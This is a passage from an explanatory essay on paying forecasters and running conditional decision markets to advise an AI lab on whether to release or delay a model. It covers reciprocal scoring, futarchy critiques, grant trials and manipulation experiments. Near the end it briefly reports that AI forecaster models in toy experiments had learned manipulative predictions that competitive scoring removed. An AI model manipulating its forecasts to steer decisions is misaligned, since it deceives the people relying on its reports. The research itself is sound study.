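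0.58 × 70% + 0.42 × 30% = 53%

The first forecaster therefore does best by reporting 53% instead of 70%. If the other forecaster reasons the same way, both will move even closer to 50%, until neither answer reflects any of their private information.

Paying for closeness to the median of a large team reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the team's members report honestly without sharing their tips, the median will almost always be 70% if the rival would launch and 30% if it wouldn't, so the best report for a forecaster who believes 70% is 58%. If the members pool their tips first, they can work out the answer almost for certain, and their median will be close to 100% or 0%. A forecaster who believes 70% should then expect the median to average 70%, which makes 70% the best report. Reciprocal scoring therefore depends on team members sharing information with each other. Karger and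 colleagues' model avoids the problem instead by assuming that forecasters start with no common view to move toward.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people to give their own answer and predict how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose a lab asks many forecasters whether a rival would launch if the lab waited. If 40% say yes but the group's average prediction was 30%, each yes scores ln(40/30) = 0.29 and each no scores ln(60/70) = −0.15. Forecasters who believe the answer is yes tend to take their own view as evidence that others believe it too. They therefore expect yes to be more common than the group predicts, so they expect to score best by answering yes.

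The method assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and differ only in their information. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. But honest answers can still be wrong, for example if a whole industry misunderstands how rivals react to releases.

### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which a well-informed person's prediction stands in for the truth. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier predictions and add their own. After each prediction, the market has a small, fixed chance of ending. When it ends, the last few forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid according to how much they moved the prediction toward the final one.

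If *r* is the final probability, a forecaster who moved the market from *p* to *q* receives

*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

For example, a forecaster who raises the estimated chance of a rival launch from 50% to 65% scores about 0.08 if the market ends at 70%, and about -0.05 if it ends at 50%. If everyone repeats the first number, those who repeat it score zero, so lazy agreement is rewarded less than in the game with Anna, Bob and Charlie.

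Forecasters near the end receive a flat fee because they could otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster. By exaggerating, they could push the final prediction toward certainty, which would raise their payment for agreeing with it. Earlier forecasters have less influence on the final prediction because later forecasters bring new information. If the lab wants an average of 20 forecasters whose payments depend on the final prediction, plus five with flat fees, it should end the market with probability 1/25, or 4%, after each prediction.

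Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, under assumptions close to those for ordinary markets. Forecasters must be rational and share the same starting beliefs. Each must also have some private information, which must be independent of the others' information given the outcome. This last condition will often fail in the AI industry, where many people hear the same rumors. Three independent tips, each 70% reliable, would justify raising a 50% forecast to 93%. If all three forecasters heard the same tip, the forecast should rise only to 70%, but a market that treats their information as independent will end at 93% and reward them for moving it there.

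*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) casts doubt on settling an ordinary market by its own final price, because nothing outside the market then constrains that price. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which correctly predicted 75% of the results. The replications took so long that the organizers paid traders according to the final prices. The market's accuracy isn't evidence that markets settled this way work, because the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results.

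Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test their own design, and they describe the results for peer prediction in general as limited and mixed. A lab that wants to pay for forecasts today has better evidence for reciprocal scoring.

### Checking forecasts for contradictions

A lab can also look for contradictions among a forecaster's answers, which requires neither an outcome nor a second group. Besides the test of conditional probabilities described earlier, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* includes several rules that a lab could apply to an option it may reject:

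| Check | Rule | Example, if the lab waits |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 65% for a rival launch means 35% for none |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same answer | "Within nine months" and the matching calendar date |
| Consequence | An event can't be likelier than something it implies | A launch within six months can't be likelier than one within nine |
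| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | If rivals A and B have chances of 40% and 50%, and both launching has 20%, then at least one launching has 70% |

Such checks are easier to run on AI forecasters than on people. A lab can ask the same model hundreds of related questions without its earlier answers affecting later ones, whereas people get tired and may notice that they are being checked.

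Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend checking forecasts for coherence, especially when real outcomes cannot be observed. They suggest presenting the same policy once as the status quo and once as a new proposal, to see whether people judge it by its effects or prefer whatever is the status quo. A lab could describe release as the default in one version of its question and waiting as the default in another. The estimated effect on rivals should be the same in both.

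Another check can catch some of the confounding that reciprocal scoring misses. The lab asks each forecaster for four probabilities: that its rival is close today, that there is a launch after an imposed wait if the rival is close, that there is one if the rival is far, and that there is one after an imposed wait overall. A forecaster who answers 50%, 80% and 30% to the first three questions should answer 55% to the last. If they answer 40%, they are probably treating the wait as evidence about the rival, and the lab can explain the question again.

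A forecaster can still pass every check and miss the whole effect of waiting. For example, they could give a launch a 60% chance under every option, whether the rival is close or far.

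## Decision markets and what their prices measure

Forecasters can also bet on how each option would turn out, with refunds for bets on the options the lab rejects, so nobody needs to know what would have happened under those options. In 1999, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed using such bets to advise decisions, as he recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*.

In a conditional market, traders get their money back if a stated condition does not occur. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a decision market as a set of conditional markets, one for each option, and a decision rule that turns their prices into a choice. The simplest rule is to take the option with the best price. Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy. People vote on the results they want, and traders bet on which policy will deliver them.

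### One trade in two markets

Suppose the lab opens a release market and a wait market. In each, a "launch" contract pays $1 if a rival launches a comparable model within nine months, and a "no launch" contract pays $1 if none does. The launch contract costs 80 cents in the release market and 65 cents in the wait market. The lab has announced it will wait if the gap between these two prices is at least 10 cents.

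One trader thinks that the chance of a rival launch is only 55% if the lab waits. She buys a no-launch contract in the wait market for 35 cents. Her result depends on what both companies do:

| | Rival launches | No rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Lab waits | Loses 35 cents | Gains 65 cents |
| Lab releases | Gets 35 cents back | Gets 35 cents back |

If the lab waits, she expects to gain 0.45 × 65 − 0.55 × 35 = 10 cents. Her purchase pushes the market's estimate down toward 55%.

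In his slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson listed three problems with these markets: decision selection bias, traders with a reason to bias the price, and too little trading. Most of the later dispute is about decision selection bias.

### What the refund does to the price

In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued that conditional markets can't be used to make decisions this way, which started a dispute that *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes. The argument has four steps:

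1. A trader gets a refund if the lab rejects the option, so only the worlds in which the lab takes it affect what the trader will pay.
2. Those worlds may differ from the others in ways that the option did not cause. This is confounding, the problem that *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had raised in 2015.
3. Letting the market decide doesn't remove the problem, because an option then wins when other traders have learned something in its favor.
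4. The price of an option therefore includes the good news that would lead the market to choose it, and an uncertain option can beat a better one.

Imagine a bent coin that is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of heads, so its average chance is 40%. Someone sells a contract that pays $1 on heads, but they will scan the coin before the flip and refund the price unless heads is at least 50% likely. The contract is worth 60 cents because the bet stands only if the coin has a 60% chance of heads. A market of well-informed traders does the same job as the scanner, though less reliably.

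Dynomight's main example has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel the bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but if traders expect to find out which kind of coin B is, they should pay almost $1 for B. If B always lands heads, the organizer will flip it and they will win. If it always lands tails, the organizer will flip A and they will get their money back.

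Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix this as long as a low price cancels the bets. Suppose two traders agree that a rival would launch in 40% of the worlds where the lab waits. For the worlds where the lab releases, one trader thinks that waiting would have led to a launch 70% of the time, and the other thinks 50%. If each set of worlds is equally likely, their causal forecasts for waiting are 55% and 45%. But their bets count only in the worlds where the lab waits, and they agree about those, so they have reason to make the same bet under any payout rule.

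The proof covers a single market that cancels bets if its price is below a fixed cutoff, whereas in a decision market the cutoff is usually the price of another option. The proof also doesn't apply if the lab sometimes takes an option regardless of its price. It rules out accurate prices in general but doesn't show how often the market would pick the wrong option.

### The coin market

Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, set up a real market on the two coins and promised to reveal coin B's type 24 hours before the market closed. Traders soon pushed coin B's price up to about 90%, even though everyone knew that its chance of heads was 59%. Another user added more markets to correct the price, but it stayed high.

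The result shows that traders understand refunds and act on them, but not that the market would have chosen badly, since by closing time everyone would know which coin was better. Hanson quotes Dynomight's concession that the final prices reflected causality.

Dynomight then described a version in which the error lasts until the decision. Each day the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends the market, a 2 reveals coin B's type, and any other number does nothing. Half the time, the market ends before the reveal, and the organizer flips B if it has the higher price. If the reveal comes first, the organizer flips B only if it always lands heads. The organizer therefore flips B in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 79.5% of all cases, and B is flipped and lands heads in 59% of all cases. A B contract is worth 0.59/0.795, or 74 cents, more than coin A's 60 cents.

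Choosing a 59% coin over a 60% coin is a small mistake, but the same rules can produce much larger ones. If B had only a 45% chance of being the good coin, its contract would still be worth 62 cents. When the market ended before the reveal, it would choose B, even though B is 15 points worse than A.

Manifold's newsletter compares the coin market to gerrymandering, in that someone has to engineer the flaw. Traders knew the exact odds, the organizer promised a reveal before the market closed, and the prices alone determined the choice. For a lab, though, such a reveal is normal, because final safety test results may arrive or a rival may demonstrate a prototype after trading starts and before the lab decides.

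In a later contest, Manifold's users played rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles and chose each move by market price. They won the best-of-seven series 4–3. Players who chose at random would win such a series half the time, so the result is almost no evidence about decision markets, as the newsletter more or less admits.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that the coin prices were badly biased and that it would be a mistake to act on them. He traced both cases to the same sequence, in which traders set prices, then information arrives, and then the decision depends on that information. He advised avoiding this sequence, which he considers feasible in practice.

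One remedy is to give traders the decision-makers' information, or let people who have it trade. Another is to announce the decision just before making it. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests measuring prices over a short period known to everyone in advance, and paying more for information just before it starts so that little new information arrives during it. If the decision date is uncertain, he would hold a new market before each possible date and include "wait to decide later" as an option. In the daily coin example, traders would then choose among coin A, coin B and waiting for the reveal.

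Hanson also thinks the bias is rare. He drew a case in which traders know only roughly what a company will be worth with and without its chief executive, while the board knows exactly. Market prices favor keeping an executive whom the board should dismiss. He built this as a worst case, and in most of the other cases he drew, the prices were not misleading. But how often the problem arises depends on how much more the decision-maker knows than the traders, and an AI lab knows much more about its own model than outsiders do.

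Hanson's last remedy is to make some decisions at random. A board might roll two dice and, if both show a one, toss a coin to choose. Bets that count only in those cases measure the effect of the choice itself. Because random changes can be expensive, he prefers to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise adopt.

In the earlier example, a lab hurries when its rival is close, so the conditional forecast of a launch if it waits is 40%, while the causal forecast is 55%. Suppose the lab randomly picks 5% of its planned releases and waits instead. If every wait counts, the waiting price rises only from 40 to about 41 cents, because the lab still chose nearly all of the waits. If only the random waits count, the price is 70 cents, because in those cases the lab wanted to release and the rival was usually close. The release price in the same kind of cases is 80 cents,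 so the gap is 10 cents, which is the true effect. A reader of Hanson's post asked whether his plan requires the bets to depend on the random choice, and in this example it does.

How well a release decision meets these conditions depends on the option:

- **Releasing now or committing today to a six-month wait.** The lab can set the hour of the decision and act before any new test results arrive. It still has to share what it knows or let informed staff trade.
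- **Widening access in stages.** Each stage can have its own market, with "stay at this stage" as an option. This is close to Hanson's plan for uncertain dates.
- **Publishing the weights.** There is one clear moment of decision. The lab could sometimes hold the weights back at random, but it couldn't responsibly publish them at random. Hanson's 5% rule requires only the former.
- **Releasing when a government may intervene.** The condition should be that the lab approves the release, which it controls. If the condition is that the release happens, the price will also reflect whatever would lead the government to allow or block it.

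FutureSearch considers the scariest failure to be the silent one, in which a decision-maker mistakes a non-causal forecast for a causal one. The lab can't detect this mistake from the price, so it has to check how it will make the decision.

### Is futarchy parasitic?

A 2026 critique went further and called futarchy "parasitic" because traders profit while bad policies harm the organization. Its main example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. The bull would do slight harm, but traders might believe that a country approves such projects only when its economy is strong. Contracts conditional on approval would then be worth more than those conditional on rejection, and the proposal would pass.

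The same could happen with a lavish launch event. Say a lab will earn $100 million this year if its business is strong and $50 million if it is weak, with equal probability, and the event would waste $5 million. If traders expect the market to approve it in 70% of the strong worlds and 30% of the weak ones, average earnings are

With the event: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 − 5 = $80 million

Without it: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = $65 million

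The event appears to add $15 million when it actually loses $5 million. According to the critique, the market can create this pattern by itself. If enough traders believe that approval signals strength, their bets can make it true. A bailout would look worse than it is, because approving one suggests that a crisis is coming.

Hanson's earlier argument partly answers this critique. If prices already reflect traders' information and the market decides immediately, traders learn nothing new about the business from approval. Anyone could see that the company is worth $5 million more without the event, whatever its condition. A trader with enough money could buy the "without" contracts until the market chose that option, and would profit because the bets would stand. A trader with too little money to do this would only get a refund. The critique therefore seems right about markets where private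 information is still arriving or where nobody can afford to correct a bad price, but it is too strong as a case against markets in general.

It also objects to random settlement. Suppose bets count only in the 1% of cases that a coin toss decides, and officials otherwise follow the higher price 80% of the time. A contractor who pushes up its own price risks losing money in only 0.5% of cases but wins the contract in about 79%, so it could afford to risk about 160 times what the contract is worth to it. An honest trader would have to tie up similar sums for a 0.5% chance that the bet counts.

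One reader proposed that traders post "lottery collateral", claims that cost about half a cent each because they pay $1 only if the random settlement happens. Honest traders would then need far less money to correct prices, but distorting prices would presumably become cheaper too.

### What Optimism's grants showed

Optimism, which runs a group of connected blockchains called the Superchain, tried futarchy in 2025. Forecasters and the existing Grants Council each picked five projects from the same 22 to receive 100,000 of its OP tokens. The grants were meant to increase the money users deposited in the projects over 84 days. The forecasters bet with play money, so they risked none of their own.

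According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, after the organizers removed 4,122 suspected bots. The forecasters' and the council's selections had two projects in common. Deposits grew by about $32.5 million more in the forecasters' selection than in the council's, but most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The forecasters picked the two projects that grew most and also the one that did worst.

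The market's forecasts were far too high. It forecast combined growth of about $239 million for the five winners, but they grew by about $31 million. Rocket Pool, which the market ranked first with a forecast of $59 million, stayed at zero, apparently because of confusion about which deposits counted. Optimism suggests that play money encouraged inflated forecasts, and that some people may have traded to influence who got the grants.

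People on the council's side also objected to the comparison, saying they had received a list of names without the projects' plans for the money, so the council couldn't use its usual skills. Optimism's organizers replied that the council had been free to run its normal application process. A comment in Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* added that Balancer & Beets' deposits had fallen when measured in the cryptocurrency ether, so much of the dollar gain came from rising prices.

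Whoever is right about the council, the market did not measure how much difference a grant would make. Forecasters estimated how much each project would grow with a grant, but nobody traded on how much it would grow without one. A project that was going to grow by $50 million anyway would therefore rank above one whose growth the grant would raise from zero to $40 million.

A follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, tested whether the grants had an effect by comparing projects just above and below the cutoff. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical forecasts, but only the fifth got a grant. Funded projects seemed to grow more until the analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth. With only five funded projects, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. The trial suggests that traders can spot some projects that will grow, but not that they can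 tell where a grant will make a difference. A lab would make the same mistake of confusing growth with the effect of a decision if it asked only which launch plan would be followed by the most users.

### MetaDAO

MetaDAO, an organization on the Solana blockchain, uses markets to govern itself and provides them to other crypto projects. Traders bet on what a project's token will be worth if a proposal passes and what it will be worth if it fails. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes a rule based on a 3% gap between the two average prices and concludes that such markets suit only decisions large enough to move the token's price.

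This limits what a lab could learn from markets on its own value. If waiting six months changed a lab's value by 1%, a 3% rule would never detect it. A market on a specific outcome, such as a rival launch, would be more sensitive but would leave out everything else the lab cares about.

Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted $2.26 million of trading on MetaDAO since the platform's second version launched in May 2024. One project, Sanctum, attracted 1,648 participants over four proposals, although some may have come hoping for free tokens. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* says MetaDAO later began moving part of each new project's trading funds into its decision markets to make trading in them easier.

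These figures show that people will trade in decision markets and that organizations will act on the prices. But they can't be used to judge whether the decisions were good, because nobody could observe what the tokens would have been worth if the organizations had made the opposite choice.

The markets also don't fully control decisions, because any three of six keyholders can remove or cancel proposals, according to Blockworks. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives a good reason for such a check. It describes ways proposers can raise a proposal's "pass" price without creating matching value, and concludes that a robust system of this kind needs human reviewers. A lab would have reviewers anyway, but they could bring back the bias by rejecting options based on facts the traders didn't know.

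### How easily traders can move the price

Refunds also allow a kind of manipulation that ordinary markets don't. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The price is 60 cents for developer A and 80 cents for B. One trader knows that the right prices are 70 and 80. Honest trading earns this trader nothing, because B's price is already correct and the manager will hire B and cancel the bets on A. But if the trader raises A to 70 and pushes B below 70, the manager will hire A, the worse developer. The trader can then expect a profit on A and will get a refund on B.

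Teschner and colleagues tested whether people manipulate decision markets. They told participants how many of the 100 balls in each of two urns were black, and had them trade on which urn was more likely to produce a black ball. When participants traded alone and the urn with the highest price was always chosen, some manipulated the market. When one other trader was present, the manipulation disappeared, since nobody could be sure of making the last trade. A rule that sometimes chose the lower-priced urn, which in theory should discourage manipulation, led to more wrong choices than always choosing the higher-priced one.

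This is encouraging, but participants earned about $2.50 each and had no stake in which urn won. They also knew the true contents of both urns, so the experiment couldn't test Dynomight's objection, which depends on traders learning from each other. Teschner and colleagues note mixed results from earlier experiments on traders who do have an outside stake. In some, these traders failed to distort prices, while in others they succeeded and misled observers.

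The best field evidence comes from Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*. They randomly pushed the price up by 5 points, down by 5 points or not at all in 817 Manifold markets. This opened a 10-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. A smaller experiment with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

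Markets with above-median trading volume recovered faster, closing 31% of the gap in a week, compared with 19% for the rest. Prices also seemed to recover faster when the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, which gave traders another estimate to go by, though this difference could be due to chance.

These were ordinary markets with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi chose ones where small trades could move the price. A lab's markets might well be similar. If someone raised the price in one of the lab's two markets by 5 points and lowered it in the other by 5, the estimated effect of waiting would change by 10 points. If the lab's markets recovered at the same rate as those in the study, three-quarters of that change would remain a week later.

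A market can also fail because people distrust it. In *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) ran laboratory markets in which managers could use prices to choose a policy. They report that managers made too little use of the prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market.

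### A market inside a lab

To get unbiased prices, a lab would have to tell traders about its unpublished test results. But publishing those results could alert rivals and attackers, and would change the outcome traders are forecasting. The 2026 critique mentions a similar problem at Ford, which ran conditional markets on possible car features but stopped settling them on real results because traders would have learned from them which features it was testing.

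The lab could restrict trading to its own staff and a few outsiders who sign confidentiality agreements. Staff who know about a failed test would then have a reason to trade on that knowledge, which is what Hanson wants. But many of them may own shares in the company or have spent a year on the model, so they may care much more about the launch than about their trading profits.

Refunds make it cheap for them to act on this. In the invented example, the launch contract costs 80 cents in the release market and 65 cents in the wait market, so the lab plans to wait. An employee who wants the launch could buy launch contracts in the wait market until the price reached 72 cents. The gap would fall from 15 cents to 8, below the lab's 10-cent threshold. The lab would then release the model, cancel the wait market and return the employee's money.

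A rival could do the reverse in a public market. Suppose the prices were 70 and 65 cents, so the lab was going to release. A rival that wanted more time could push the first price up to 76. The lab would then wait and refund the rival's bets, so the manipulation would cost the rival money only if it failed. Even then, the rival could profit from its bets, because it controls whether its own model launches.

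Other traders can push the price back, but they profit only if they move it far enough to change the decision. Otherwise they just get a refund. The market therefore needs well-funded traders with no stake in the launch, and few people both fit that description and know much about a lab's competitors.

A small market also gives traders little reason to take part. Suppose the lab will decide in six months and has only a 10% chance of waiting. A trader who finds a 10-cent error in the wait market expects to gain 1 cent, while 35 cents in a savings account at 4% would earn about 0.7 cents in that time. The lab could attract traders by funding the market. Velora, a crypto project, proposed in *PIP-72* to put $50,000 into a nonbinding trial and expected to get nearly all of it back. A lab could easily afford that. However, a larger subsidy also attracts people who know more than the outsiders,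 and the outsiders may then stop trading because they expect to lose.

A public market on whether the lab should make an immediate release reveals to rivals that it has a model ready. If the price indicates that a rival launch is very likely whether or not the lab releases, competitors may hurry because they expect each other to launch. The lab could keep the prices private and use them only as advice. That would stop rivals from reading or moving them, but employees could still push the price toward the launch they want.

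## Paying for honest forecasts when the forecast decides the action

An employee who wants a launch may distort a forecast to get it. Even forecasters who don't care what the lab does can have a reason to lie if the lab pays them for accuracy and uses their forecasts to choose. They get a score only for the option the lab takes, so they may steer the lab toward the option on which they expect to score best.

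### When a lie earns a better score

Suppose a lab is considering two launch plans, A and B. It asks a forecaster how likely each plan is to succeed, meaning to reach its targets without a serious incident. The lab will take the plan with the higher forecast and pay the forecaster according to 1 minus the squared error. The forecaster believes A has a 60% chance of success and B has a 10% chance.

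If the forecaster is honest, the lab takes A, and the expected score is

0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.76

The forecaster could instead report 5% for A and 10% for B. The lab then takes B, which will probably fail, and the expected score is

0.1 × (1 − 0.9²) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.91

The same score would reward honesty if the lab's choice didn't depend on the forecast. It fails here because nobody compares the false 5% with a result, and because B is easier to predict. A plan with a 60% chance of success is close to a coin toss, so even a forecaster who knows the exact odds gets a mediocre score on it.

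Forecasters face the same temptation in the rival example. They put the chance of a rival launch at 80% if the lab releases and 65% if it waits, and the lab will wait if the gap is at least 10 points. A forecaster who believes these numbers expects to score 0.84 if the lab releases and 0.77 if it waits. If the forecaster instead reports 75% for waiting, the gap shrinks to 5 points, so the lab releases and never checks the 75% forecast.

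Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives a medical example. A patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The outcome is more predictable without the care, so a forecaster rewarded for accuracy does best by claiming that the care would raise the risk of death above 90%, which leads the hospital to withhold it.

Many markets pay traders for improving on the current forecast, so a trader may steer the decision toward the option whose forecast they can correct, as in the earlier example of the manager and the two developers. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, work through a similar case of a company choosing between investments in solar and wind power. The last trader thinks the market is too optimistic about solar but right about wind. An honest correction would lead the company to choose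 wind and earn the trader nothing. By also claiming wind has no chance, the trader gets the company to choose solar and can expect to earn 2/9 of a point.

### Giving every option a chance

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues found a two-part remedy. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts are, and divides each score by the chance it had given the option it took. The random decisions keep forecasters honest, whereas Hanson wanted them so that market prices would measure effects.

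Say the lab takes the plan with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. An honest forecaster expects

0.95 × (0.76 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.91 / 0.05) = 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67

The probabilities cancel, so on average the forecaster earns as much as if the lab had tried both plans and scored both forecasts. The forecaster therefore no longer gains by changing which plan the lab prefers. Reporting 5% for A now lowers the expected score for A from 0.76 to 0.46, and the total to about 1.37.

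Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant rarely picks, unless the assistant might pick any question and gives the rarely picked ones proportionally more weight.

They prove that some payment rule can make honesty the single best policy in a decision market if and only if the decision rule has full support, meaning that it gives every option a positive chance of being chosen whatever the forecasts are.

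Dividing by the probability shows that full support is enough. It is also necessary. Suppose the market's final forecasts lead the lab to rule out B. Two forecasters agree about A, but one gives B a 10% chance of success and the other gives it 90%. Since the lab will never try B, any given report has the same expected payment for both forecasters, so the same report is best for both, even though it can't be honest for both.

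The guarantee assumes that forecasters care only about their average payment. It also covers each forecast separately, so someone who trades several times might still mislead others early and profit by correcting them later.

Getting honest forecasts this way has two drawbacks for the lab. It sometimes takes the plan it believes is worse, which in the example lowers the chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. It also has to make very large payments when it takes an option it rarely chooses. At $1,000 a point, a forecaster can earn at most $1,053 if the lab takes A but up to $20,000 if it takes B. If the lab cut its chance of choosing B to 0.1%, it would almost always take its preferred plan, but the largest possible payment would rise to $1 million. Chen and colleagues prove that the possible loss has no upper limit as the chance of choosing an option approaches zero.

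A budget therefore sets a minimum chance for each option. If a forecast can earn up to $1,000 before dividing by the option's chance, and the lab has set aside $50,000, every option must have at least a 2% chance of being chosen. With the 24 release strategies counted at the start, the lab could choose its favorite at most 54% of the time.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* turns this design into contracts that people can trade. A winning contract pays $1 divided by the chance that the lab picks the option in question, and the lab gives no refunds. If the lab has a 5% chance of waiting, a contract on a rival launch after a wait pays $20. A trader who puts the chance of that launch at 65% would value the contract at 0.05 × 0.65 × $20, or 65 cents.

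The trader can lose at most the 65 cents, but will lose it more than 95% of the time. The lab takes the larger risk, because traders can buy as many contracts as they like. If it sold 10,000 at 65 cents each, it would collect $6,500 and might owe $200,000. Outside insurers could take on some of this risk. The contracts are easier for traders to use than a scoring formula, but the lab still has to choose at random.

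### Asking for a recommendation

A lab that won't choose at random can ask its forecasters to recommend one option and predict how much value that option alone will produce. Oesterheld and Conitzer study this setup with a single expert in *Decision Scoring Rules*. The decision-maker always follows the recommendation and pays the expert according to the prediction and the result.

One such rule pays *m* × *y* − *m*²/2, where *m* is the predicted value and *y* is the actual value, which is 1 if the launch succeeds and 0 if it fails. An expert who recommends plan A and honestly predicts 0.6 expects to earn 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18. Recommending B would earn an expected 0.005 at best. The expert therefore wants the lab to take the better plan, and exaggerating that plan's value lowers the expected payment.

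The rule works like selling the expert shares in the launch at a rising price. An expert who thinks a full share is worth 60 cents keeps buying until the price reaches 60 cents. The size of the purchase reveals the estimate, and the expert then owns a stake in the launch's success.

Under such a rule, the lab gives up almost every other forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the rule can't also reward the expert for predicting other details of the outcome correctly, because the expert would then favor options whose details are easy to predict. The lab could pay for an honest recommendation to wait and an honest estimate of how well waiting would turn out, but not for the forecast of an 80% chance of a rival launch if the lab releases, or for separate estimates of misuse and revenue under the recommended plan.

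The method extends to several experts, with restrictions. None of them may profit when the launch goes badly, so they can't bet against the launch as traders in an ordinary market can. The lab also can't pay them in proportion to how much they changed its mind.

The lab also has to put a number on the result. It could use the value of the company's shares, but that mostly reflects profit, so an expert who owned shares might recommend a lucrative launch that harms outsiders. The lab could instead announce a points system that adds a set number of points for each benefit and subtracts a set number for each incident. Hudson objects that decision-makers often find it hard to specify everything they value, which seems especially true of a major release. The method is better suited to smaller choices, such as which of two prices will bring in more revenue.

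### Separating the payment from the choice

Forecasters can profit from influencing the lab's choice because that choice determines which of their forecasts are scored. Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem by scoring forecasts for every option, including the ones the lab rejects, against another team's median forecast.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes using private evidence in place of the other team's median. For example, a lab might have the result of an unpublished safety test. It would pay forecasters to predict that result accurately, then combine their forecasts with its own evidence and take the best option every time. A lab with no evidence of its own could give one adviser a share of the proceeds in return for the adviser's evidence, or pay two people for reports that agree.

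The forecasts are then about the evidence, and the lab has to work out what they imply about the launch. Suppose a launch is equally likely to succeed or fail, and each party's evidence about it is right two-thirds of the time. A forecaster whose evidence points to success should put the chance of success at 67%, but the chance that the lab's evidence also points to success at only 56%.

Wang and Pfeiffer tested the method in a simulation with three simple learning programs as forecasters, and left tests with people for later work. After about 5 million training steps, the decision-maker chose as well as a statistical model that had all the evidence. The method assumes that everyone's evidence is independent and that the forecasters don't collude with whoever holds the proxy.

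A lab could try this method on safety questions by holding back some of its test results. But a forecaster who correctly predicts a danger that the tests miss earns nothing for it. The method is less useful for questions about rivals, because a lab is unlikely to have private evidence of how a competitor would respond to a six-month wait.

Hudson's own solution is to make two forecasters compete, scoring each on their accuracy minus their opponent's. If both are honest about plans A and B, both score zero. Suppose instead that one reports 5% for A while the other honestly reports 60%. If the lab averages their forecasts and A still looks better than B, the lab takes A and the liar expects to score −0.30. A forecaster also gains nothing by steering the lab toward a predictable plan, because that raises both forecasters' accuracy equally. The lab can therefore always take the option that looks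 best.

Hudson's proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, a forecaster can again gain by lying, as in the solar and wind example. Suppose both forecasters believe that A has a 60% chance, but one knows that B has a 10% chance while the other reports 50%. The better-informed forecaster can report 0% for A and 11% for B. The averages are then 30% for A and 30.5% for B, so the lab chooses B, and the forecaster who lied expects to outscore the other by 0.16.

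Two copies of one AI forecaster with the same briefing fit Hudson's assumption better than two people do, although they would also make the same mistakes. In Hudson's toy-environment experiments, training AI models with this kind of competition made their predictions more accurate and could remove manipulative behavior they had already learned.

With any of these methods, the lab must also decide which outcomes to ask about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) gives the example of choosing whether to keep old software or deploy an update. Merging "exceeds target" and "meets target" into one outcome doesn't change the choice, but merging "minor failure" and "major failure" as well does. A lab should likewise ask about minor and major incidents separately. However, it never sees the results of the options it rejects, so it can't tell whether it left out an outcome that mattered for one of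 them.

### Forecasters with a stake in the launch

Random choice doesn't protect a lab from forecasters who care which option it takes. In the example where the lab takes the favored plan 95% of the time, someone who wants plan B could report just under 35% for A and just over 35% for B. This lie lowers their score by 0.125 points on average and raises B's chance from 5% to 95%. At $1,000 a point, lying is worthwhile for anyone who would gain more than about $139 from B. An employee with shares in the company could easily have far more than that at stake.

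Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, suggests adjusting the forecaster's pay to cancel out their stake in the decision. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain is likely enough, in a private banquet hall. The town's weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the forecaster values the choice of the hall at $500, the mayor can subtract $500 from the forecaster's fee whenever she chooses it, so that the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating the chance of rain.

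The forecaster might refuse to take part on these terms, so the mayor may have to raise the basic fee by up to $500. Boutilier therefore advises decision-makers to look for experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests match their own.

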